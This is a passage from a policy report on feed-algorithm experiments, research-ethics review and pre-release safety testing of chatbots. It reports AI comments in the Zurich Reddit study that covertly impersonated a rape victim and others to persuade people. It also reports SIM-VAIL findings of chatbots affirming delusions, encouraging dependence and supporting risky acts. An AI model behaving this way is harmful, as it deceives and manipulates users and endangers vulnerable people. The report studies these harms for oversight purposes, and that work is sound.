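Social media companies can alter their feeds without asking anyone, as Facebook did in its experiment on users' emotions. To run a similar experiment, outside researchers need volunteers and either the company's cooperation or another way to change what people see.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of several experiments that Meta and academics worked on together during the 2020 US election. The researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

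Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For some of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of friends, pages and groups on their own political side, which reduced the share of posts from these sources from about 54% to 36%. Meta's researchers took part in the study, but the company could not block the results.

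In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Some had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27% more from political activists. It also favoured conservative posts.

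A browser extension can make finer changes, because it can reorder the posts in a feed before the user sees them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used one with 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Three-quarters of the participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X.

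*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X, testing five alternative rankings with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking promoted thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
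|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale |
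| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, pooled | 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations less polarised |

### Why some experiments found a change

Switching off a feed's algorithm may not undo its effects. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the same accounts as before, so the chronological feed still showed them many of the same people. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had already been using the algorithm before the study.

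Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who choose X's chronological feed are unlike other users. Only 24% of the participants had been using it, and they were older and better educated on average than the rest. Adjusting for such traits did not change the result, but the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. If the first explanation is right, a regulator who tests a recommender by switching it off for existing users will underestimate its influence, and a test on new users would be better.

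The experiments also changed different parts of the feed. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, and only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who saw a lot of political posts, about a third of those they viewed, and removed nearly all of the most hostile ones. If a small part of the feed has a large effect, researchers can easily miss it when they change the whole feed slightly.

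Whether researchers find an effect also depends on which outcome they measure. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions about current events, such as whether the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were acceptable, but not party loyalty or feelings about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Researchers who measured only polarisation would have found no political effect.

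Some of the apparent disagreement comes from limited precision. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is precise by the standards of this research. But the effect Stray and colleagues found was about a quarter of that size, so the Facebook experiment could easily have missed it. The results are compatible, and both effects would fall below most thresholds anyone is likely to propose for an individual user.

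Stray and colleagues' result is a little fragile. They examined ten main outcomes, so it would not be surprising if one passed the usual significance test by chance. But all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

None of these experiments measured what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everybody. Politicians and professional creators write posts that rank well, and would presumably adapt to a new ranking. People also influence their friends. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds doesn't change what people post, so it could miss much of a recommender's effect on a country. Browser extensions also work on computers, while people mostly use social media on their phones.

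The experiments suggest that making feeds less hostile need not reduce engagement much. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the longer trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Participants in that trial also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, perhaps because some of the rankings replaced posts they valued with ones that challenged their views.

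### Time people would rather not spend

A feed can take up more of someone's evening than they wanted without changing any of their opinions. ITIF objected to laws against "excessive" use, arguing that nobody has defined how much is too much. Economists measure excess by comparing how much people use an app with how much they would use it if they had full self-control, so a regulator doesn't have to choose a number of hours.

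In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated this difference with a randomised experiment. It involved roughly 2,000 American adults, according to their Brookings policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*. In one part, the economists temporarily paid people to reduce their social media use. People continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. In the other part, people could set limits on their own future screen time, and this substantially reduced their use. Someone who already spent as long on their phone as they wished would have no reason to set a limit.

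From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on an economic model of how habits form and how well people foresee their own behaviour, and a different model could give a different figure. The evidence also suggests that people pay little attention to how their habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. If so, asking people in a survey whether they use an app too much will miss some of the problem, and so will a law that relies on them to switch on a time limit.

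This measure captures loss of control better than hours of use do. A chess enthusiast who watches for four hours and would choose to do so again has no excess use, while someone who plans on ten minutes and stays for an hour has fifty minutes of it. One weakness is that people's plans are not always better than what they end up doing. Another is that the 31% covers all the reasons people overuse social media. To find out how much of it autoplay causes, a company would have to remove autoplay for a random group of users and see whether they came closer to their own limits.

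Deactivation studies measure the effect of giving up a platform completely. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports one such study from the 2022 French presidential election and pools its results with those of earlier studies. The pooled estimate is that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. Few people would notice an effect of this size, which is the same as the hypothetical System A's effect on each user.

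There is also some evidence of political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation, and one from 2020 in which it reduced support for Trump, though the second result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who deactivate Facebook lose their friends' news, their groups and the advertisements as well as the ranking. These studies therefore measure the effect of the whole platform, and a regulator can learn little from them about which feature to change.

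### The European Commission's case against TikTok

In 2026 the European Commission reached three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act. The first, in February, concerned addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

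Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November the Commission turned to what it calls the rabbit hole effect, in which a feed keeps recommending similar videos based on what a user has watched. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes the Commission's concern about sequences of videos on sadness, isolation, body image and mental health struggles. All of these findings are preliminary, so they do not yet establish that TikTok broke the law.

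Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In its November findings, the Commission accuses TikTok of doing both inadequately. The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok's feed made anyone depressed, so this case is much easier to make than one under Article 5 of the AI Act, where a regulator must show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm. A company that has never measured its feed's effect on users can't defend itself by saying that nobody else has measured it either.

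Evidence from outside the company can still help to show that a risk was serious enough to assess. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that the findings echo two major studies by Amnesty International, which documented how TikTok's feed can lead children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents. This is good evidence of what the feed shows but weaker evidence of how it affects viewers, because unhappy teenagers may look for such videos themselves. Similarly, Milli and colleagues cite later studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had assumed that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

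Most of the feed experiments measured political attitudes in adults, so they are of limited use here. The self-control trial is more relevant to the February findings, although it did not isolate endless scrolling or autoplay. The most informative trial of the rabbit hole effect would limit how many similar videos a random group of users saw in a row, then compare their mood and sleep with other users' some weeks later. TikTok could run that trial, but outside researchers would struggle to because a browser extension can't reorder the feed in a phone app.

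A court hearing a claim about one teenager would need the teenager's viewing history, medical records and accounts from people who knew them, in addition to experimental results. Even a well-run experiment gives only an average effect, and if that average is 0.05 standard deviations, the feed could have done nothing to this teenager or seriously harmed them.

If the Commission confirms its findings on addictive design, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. The Commission has suggested that TikTok change the design of its app. Isola expects the November findings to have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

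## Ethics review of experiments on people

If TikTok ran a trial on its American users to test whether rabbit holes harm them, US research rules would not require it to ask their permission. A university team running the same trial on a government grant would first need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people.

Ethics review boards decide how much risk researchers may impose on people before anyone knows the results. A regulator of AI systems faces much the same decision about a product, but the boards' rules are designed for studies with a limited number of participants and an end date.

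### What the US rules cover

The main American rules are in Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46), and eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* gives the text as of June 2026. They apply to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. They define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies by intervening in their life, interacting with them, or using private information that identifies them. Intervening includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, so reordering a person's feed would count.

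Most product tests still fall outside the rules. Companies usually pay for their own tests, so no federal department is involved. They also usually want to learn which version of their product works better, not something true of people in general. KevinMD (2014) gives the example of Google, which ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that got the most clicks on advertisements.

As KevinMD points out, this creates a strange incentive, because a company that manipulates its users' feelings attracts less criticism if it doesn't publish the results. A few states go further than the federal rules. Maryland has applied them to all research on people in the state since 2002, whoever pays for it.

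Where the rules apply, the board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not take part in decisions in which they have a conflicting interest. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

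### Minimal risk

Much of an ethics review depends on whether a study involves more than "minimal risk". A risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more probable or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is similar to an influence threshold and, like most of the laws discussed earlier, does not set a numerical limit.

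Daily life is an awkward standard for minimal risk in experiments with AI systems, because these systems are already part of it. If people's feeds already make them angry and their companion apps already send messages begging them not to leave, an experiment that does the same arguably adds no more than minimal risk. As ordinary products become more manipulative, researchers could classify more manipulation as minimal risk. Comparing each product with a fixed older version, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

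The standard also concerns the risk to each participant, which makes much more sense for a study than for a product. Suppose a feature has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious breakdown. In a trial with 1,000 people, the expected number of breakdowns is 0.01, and a board might reasonably call the risk minimal. If the product has 100 million users, the expected number is 1,000.

The rules tell boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a study of what makes chatbots persuasive should therefore ignore whether a company might use the findings to mislead voters. This is sensible for a small committee with no authority over what happens after the study, but an influence threshold is meant to address those later effects.

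### Short experiments and informed consent

Some research is exempt from most of these requirements, including studies of "benign behavioral interventions". The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect on participants. The researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Participants must be adults who agree in advance to take part. If the researchers plan to deceive participants about the study's purpose, participants must first agree to be deceived.

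An advisory committee interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, in guidance published by the US health department (HHS, 2017). One of its examples of a study that would qualify randomly assigns students to browse a social network or a news site, then times their efforts to solve an impossible puzzle. A study using a simulated dating app on which every student is rejected would not qualify, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated. Playing music every night for two weeks to nursing-home patients who had agreed to it would be harmless but not brief.

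By this standard, a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot about tax policy could qualify for the exemption, but a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot could not, even if it turned out to do no harm. The exemption never covers children, which may be one reason there are so few trials on adolescents.

Outside the exemptions, researchers normally need informed consent. They must explain the study's purpose, length and foreseeable risks, and tell people that they can refuse or leave without penalty. A board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and will not harm participants' rights or welfare. To get a waiver, researchers who use identifiable private information must also show that they need it in that form. Researchers who receive a waiver must tell participants about the study afterwards where appropriate.

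### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, to find out whether emotions spread through written posts. Its software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Each time users opened their feed, the software left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of that viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random.

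Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and people who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words per ten thousand. Both effects had a Cohen's d of about 0.02, a tenth of what is conventionally called a small effect, and the researchers could detect them only because each group had about 155,000 people. Word counts are a poor measure of mood, since people may write more cheerfully to fit in with cheerful friends.

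Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, identifies two main objections to the study, which had little to do with the size of the effect: users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service, and nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The researchers had argued in their article that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. But the policy didn't describe the experiment or let anyone leave it, and *Forbes* reported that it didn't mention research until four months after the experiment.

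Hancock was a professor at Cornell University. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces Cornell's statement that he had access only to the results and never to the data. Cornell's review board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people, so the study needed no review. Facebook had no duty to hold a review because it was a private company, and Cornell saw no duty because Facebook had done the experiment. Under this interpretation, a professor can help plan and write up an experiment without any board considering the participants.

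The journal published an expression of concern by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, but did not retract the article. Verma wrote that the federal rules did not prevent the researchers from using the data, but that the way Facebook collected it may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

A board might well have approved the experiment. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in 2014 that a board could plausibly have judged the risk minimal and waived consent, since Facebook constantly altered its users' feeds. The weakness of the daily-life standard is that it counts such routine alterations as part of daily life, but Meyer's conclusion seems right for an effect this small. A board would probably still have asked why Facebook could not tell the participants afterwards, since it could have messaged all of them at almost no cost.

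### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview. On this forum, which had about 3.8 million members, people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, so deltas are a ready-made measure of persuasion.

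The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. One model received only the post. Another also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third had been trained on comments that had won deltas.

The draft article *Can AI Change Your View?* reported success rates of 17% for the model that saw only the post, 18% for the personalised one and 9% for the one trained on past comments, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The comparison with humans was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the later contests between AI models and debaters. Personal information added very little, as Hackenburg and colleagues also found in Britain.

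Forum members did not know that they were in an experiment or arguing with a machine. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers checked each comment before posting it, so they knew about these false identities. They had also used a model to guess users' traits and falsely told it that the users had given informed consent.

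Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one had gone to an ethics committee. The committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. But this advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's rules and told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. The moderators said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

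The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

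The researchers' best defence was that asking for consent would have made people wary and spoiled the experiment. But there were other ways to study the question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' arguments on posts copied from the same forum without deceiving anyone there. Velez and colleagues later studied covert persuasion in volunteers who knew they were in a study. Both methods are somewhat less realistic, but they avoid leading grieving or frightened people to confide in an invented rape victim.

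Under the US rules, the experiment could not have used the exemption for benign interventions, because nobody had agreed to be deceived. It would have needed a waiver of consent, and the board would have had to decide whether the impersonations involved only minimal risk. The rules would have fitted some of the damage poorly, because even forum members who had never received one of the comments now had reason to doubt whether anyone they argued with was human.

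### The DETOUR Act

In 2014, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Facebook's experiment. He later proposed a law that would have covered such experiments. He introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on ‘dark patterns’*. The bill was best known for seeking to ban dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices such as handing over their data. It also contained rules for research by online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period.

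The definition of that research narrowed between the 2021 and 2023 versions of the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*, or DETOUR Act. The 2021 version defined it as the study of "overt or observable actions or mental phenomena inferred from behavior", which would cover almost any product test, including Google's test of shades of blue. The 2023 version covered only research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users".

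The 2023 definition would have covered Facebook's experiment but excluded much of what this report has described. It would not cover an attempt to change people's beliefs with facts. A company testing whether the phrase "one more thing" kept people in a companion app could say it wanted to increase time spent, not to alter anyone's emotions.

The 2023 bill would have barred companies from dividing users into groups for such research without each person's express consent. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent. Companies apparently could not have run these experiments on anyone under 17 at all, because the bill would not have recognized their consent. Companies would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days. They would also have had to set up an independent review board with the power to reject studies, and to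 give the FTC the members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest.

The think tank American Action Forum objected that the bill would massively extend the FTC's authority. None of the versions became law. The 2023 bill went to the Senate commerce committee on the day Warner introduced it, and Congress Docket's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

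The US Congress is still considering a narrower measure in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which is unrelated to the EU's KIDS Act proposal. The House passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The bill would bar platforms from knowingly doing market or product research on people under 17, except to improve privacy, security, safety or transparency, according to a summary from Rep. Guthrie's office, *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*.

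Under the safety exception, a platform could probably still test whether autoplay makes teenagers sleep less. It could not run a test only to learn whether autoplay keeps them watching, but this provision would not stop it from turning autoplay on for all of them. The provision covers only platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' own content, so it would not apply to most companion apps.

### Company review boards

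Some companies have set up review boards although no law required them to. After the outcry in 2014, Facebook created a review process run by senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC), an internal board chaired by independent academics, supervised the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

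At the end of those experiments, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they understood what had been done to them. This was a sensible precaution because the model had given them one-sided advice about money and health.

An internal board can see confidential plans and details of an unreleased model, which a company might refuse to show outsiders. But the company appoints the board and can decide how much to reveal about its decisions. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) of Google DeepMind warns that a method may serve a company's commercial goals without being in participants' interests. The federal rules would bar members with such a conflict of interest from the decision, which, read strictly, might exclude everyone the company pays. Universities have interests of their own, including grants and publicity, and the Zurich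 case shows that a university committee can also fail.

It is hard to tell how common ethics review is in AI research. McKee counted papers with human participants at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About half of the NeurIPS papers reported an independent ethics review, but only a tenth of the AAAI papers did. Some of the other studies may have had a review that the researchers did not mention.

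The DETOUR Act would have required a board to disclose its membership, pay and reporting lines to the FTC. Publishing those details would help outsiders judge the board's independence, but publishing its decisions would probably help more. For example, outsiders might doubt the independence of a board that had approved 400 proposals in a row without asking for changes.

### Sorting studies before the results exist

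American rules for medical devices offer a better model for an influence threshold than minimal risk does. They classify studies of experimental devices, which can include software, as significant-risk or nonsignificant-risk. A study is significant-risk if the device could seriously endanger participants' health, safety or welfare. It then needs approval from both a review board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it starts, whereas a nonsignificant-risk study needs only the board's approval.

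The company or researcher running the study proposes a category and explains why. The board can disagree, and the FDA has the final say. Each has to judge how badly things could go, based on the device's purpose, the people who will use it and what is known about similar devices. They can do this without knowing how large the device's effect is.

Nonsignificant risk and minimal risk are different categories. UMass Lowell's guide *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* warns researchers not to justify a nonsignificant-risk category merely by stating that a study involves minimal risk. For instance, an app that asks people with mild anxiety to face situations they fear might upset them more than an ordinary day does, without putting them in serious danger. A study of that app would involve more than minimal risk but not significant risk.

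A rule for AI systems could use similar categories:

| Change to a product | Possible category | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| New button colour | Negligible risk | None |
| New ranking formula for an adult news feed | Nonsignificant risk | Review board |
| Companion for teenagers, trained to prolong conversations | Significant risk | Review board and regulator |

The middle row is debatable, and a formula that promoted videos about self-harm would belong in the last row. Companies would have an incentive to choose the lower category. Researchers face a similar temptation, and under UMass Lowell's guidance, calling a chatbot a "wellness" tool is not enough if their study tests it as a treatment. By the same principle, a company could not avoid the last category by calling its AI companion a homework helper.

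The guidance also covers changes to the model during a study. It suggests keeping the version fixed, pausing recruitment if the model changes materially, and getting the board's approval for changes that affect risk. This is easy enough in a month-long study, but a company that updates its chatbot every week would need a rule about which updates count as a new product.

### Whether products should need review

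The case for reviewing product changes rests on how many people they reach. Facebook's experiment affected 689,003 people for a week. If Facebook had instead permanently removed some emotional posts from every feed, the change would have reached all its users, who numbered 1.23 billion by the end of 2013, according to *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*. No research rule would have required a review. Without a comparison group, the effect might have gone unnoticed, but that would not have made the change any safer.

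But reviewing tests could make companies less willing to measure anything. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist can print it on their badges, put it on a poster, or randomly assign patients to one of the two and see which works better. People often objected to the experiment even though they accepted either measure for every patient.

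Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disagree about how general this is. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than the worst policy it tested. If they are right, companies could avoid most of the anger by testing only policies that people would accept anyway. Both findings come from people's reactions to described scenarios, so they do not show what companies would do under a new law.

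Even if the public had no objection to experiments, a law that required consent and review only for comparisons would encourage companies to release features to everyone without comparing anything. The DETOUR Act had this flaw, because its consent rule applied to dividing users into groups for research but not to giving them all the same untested feature.

A better law would require review of the change itself, whether or not the company planned to measure its effects, so that a company couldn't avoid review by skipping the trial. If a company could lawfully release either of two versions to everyone, and nobody knows which is better, randomly assigning users to one or the other exposes them to no more risk than an ordinary release. Such trials could reasonably go ahead without individual consent, provided users could find out about them afterwards.

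This reasoning does not excuse every experiment. The Zurich researchers were not choosing between two versions of a product, and Reddit's users would not have encountered those invented people without the study. It is fair to require researchers to ask for consent before they create a risk that people would not otherwise face.

Another objection is that boards know how to judge study protocols but not products. These written plans state who will take part, what will happen to them, how long the study will last and when the researchers will stop it. A companion app may have none of these limits. Its benefits also go to users who chose it, and a committee of five people has no obvious right to decide whether those benefits are worth the risk.

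Boards have some powers that would suit products. They review riskier studies at least once a year, researchers must promptly report unexpected problems to them, and they can suspend a study linked to unexpected serious harm. A law could also require a product board to consider effects on the whole population, which the research rules require boards to ignore. Sorting changes by risk would spare the board from reviewing trivial ones, such as a new shade of blue.

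Stopping a product is harder than stopping a study. Participants in a month-long trial expect it to end, but users of an AI companion may be distressed if it suddenly disappears, so a board might have to order gradual changes instead. Boards will sometimes misjudge the risks, and a protocol limits the damage when they do. A board could more safely approve a new companion for 1% of its intended users for a month than for all of them indefinitely, as long as the company had to measure the effects and stop if they were bad.

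## Testing before release

A board that lets a company test a new companion on 1% of its intended users first needs some evidence that the companion won't harm them. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would also require companies to assess the risks before they deploy a chatbot that minors can use. Six kinds of test can supply such evidence. The table orders them roughly by how much money they cost and how many people they expose to risk.

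| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists' time with the system | Opinions and examples of bad replies | Rare failures |
| Scripted prompts | Fixed messages or conversations | Share of acceptable replies | How the conversation would have continued |
| Simulated users | Profiles for a language model to play | Ratings of whole conversations | Effects on people |
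| Short trial | Volunteers, for minutes or hours | Immediate changes in belief, mood or intentions | Anything that builds up or fades |
| Trial over weeks | Volunteers, a comparison group, repeated questionnaires | Changes in dependence, loneliness and social life | Rare harms and slower effects |
| Staged rollout | A small share of real users | Usage, ratings and complaints | Whatever the company doesn't measure |

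### Expert review and scripted prompts

Experts can follow a hunch, so they sometimes find problems that nobody has defined yet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that employees who know the company's rules for model behaviour talk to each new model before release, which they call "vibe checks". Outside experts often have to wait until the product is released. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media reached this judgement in October 2026, after the product failed in five areas.

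A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had reported that the new model did better than the previous one in all six categories of the company's tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. (A system card is a company's description of a model's tests and risks.) These findings are compatible because a model can improve and still not be safe enough for a 14-year-old.

The tests for under-18s use scripted prompts. OpenAI takes difficult examples from real conversations, has the new model write a reply, and uses another model to check whether the reply breaks the company's policies. In October 2025 it added prompts on emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, to check that the model does not encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. According to the company's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August version of its GPT-5.6 Sol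 model gave acceptable replies to 92.1% of the emotional-reliance prompts for teenagers and 80.8% of those on eating disorders.

OpenAI builds these test sets around cases that earlier models handled badly, so a score of 92.1% does not mean that 7.9% of ordinary replies to teenagers are unacceptable. A regulator could use such scores to compare two versions of a model, but not to enforce a limit on how often bad replies occur.

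Scripted prompts also become less useful over time. OpenAI had to replace its earlier set because recent models scored close to the maximum. A script stops after one reply, so it can't reveal a chatbot that at first declines to be a user's girlfriend but agrees after the eighth request.

Many tests have focused on emergencies such as suicide. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to develop a set of test conversations, released in September 2026, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). These everyday topics are closer to the situations in which dependence might develop.

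### SIM-VAIL

Testers can use simulated users to study conversations that develop over many exchanges. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated users in their SIM-VAIL method to test nine chatbots for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which supportive replies make a user's problem worse. For example, telling someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder that their door is surely locked brings relief but also encourages them to ask again.

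Three psychiatrists wrote 30 profiles of simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or a strong fear of abandonment) with one of six aims. The user might want agreement with a distorted belief, reassurance that lets them avoid something, a close relationship with the chatbot, help with something risky, help playing down their symptoms, or admiration for their suffering.

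Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and try to elicit a harmful reply without directly requesting instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. There were three conversations for each combination of profile and chatbot, or 810 in total.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 scales. One measured concerning behaviour overall, and others covered particular problems, such as playing along with delusions, inviting dependence, supporting risky actions and making light of symptoms.

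On the overall scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Chatbots responded worst to simulated users with psychosis or mania and best to those with OCD. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies, so a company that tested only with healthy users would have missed much of the problem.

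The replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, especially when the user wanted a close relationship with the chatbot or admiration for an extreme state. In about 500 conversations, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on average, a modest improvement. A company could make such corrections automatically.

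### How well doctors agreed with the ratings

To validate the ratings, Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate 375 single exchanges. Most found the simulated users believable, and they judged a message clearly artificial in only 1% of their ratings. The doctors' safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of the model that rated single exchanges, while the ratings of two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated at 0.41.

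The model agreed with the doctors slightly more than they agreed with each other, but mainly because they agreed with each other so little. Ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also rated a third of the conversations and agreed much more closely with the automated ratings (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but had helped design the test.

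The results also depended on which model ran the test. When GPT-5 played the users and did the rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still lower than any other chatbot's original score. But with a legal limit of 1.5, the chatbot would have passed the original test and failed the one run by GPT-5.

Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a "risk floor", partly because 30 profiles cannot represent every kind of patient. That seems too strong, because their simulated users were trying to elicit bad replies, which most real users don't do. The scores may well overstate how often such replies occur in ordinary use, and are better evidence of where each chatbot is weak.

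### Simulated users in system cards

OpenAI runs similar tests on its models. Simulated users try to elicit bad replies in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. The August 2026 results compare two new models with the model ChatGPT had been using.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
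|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

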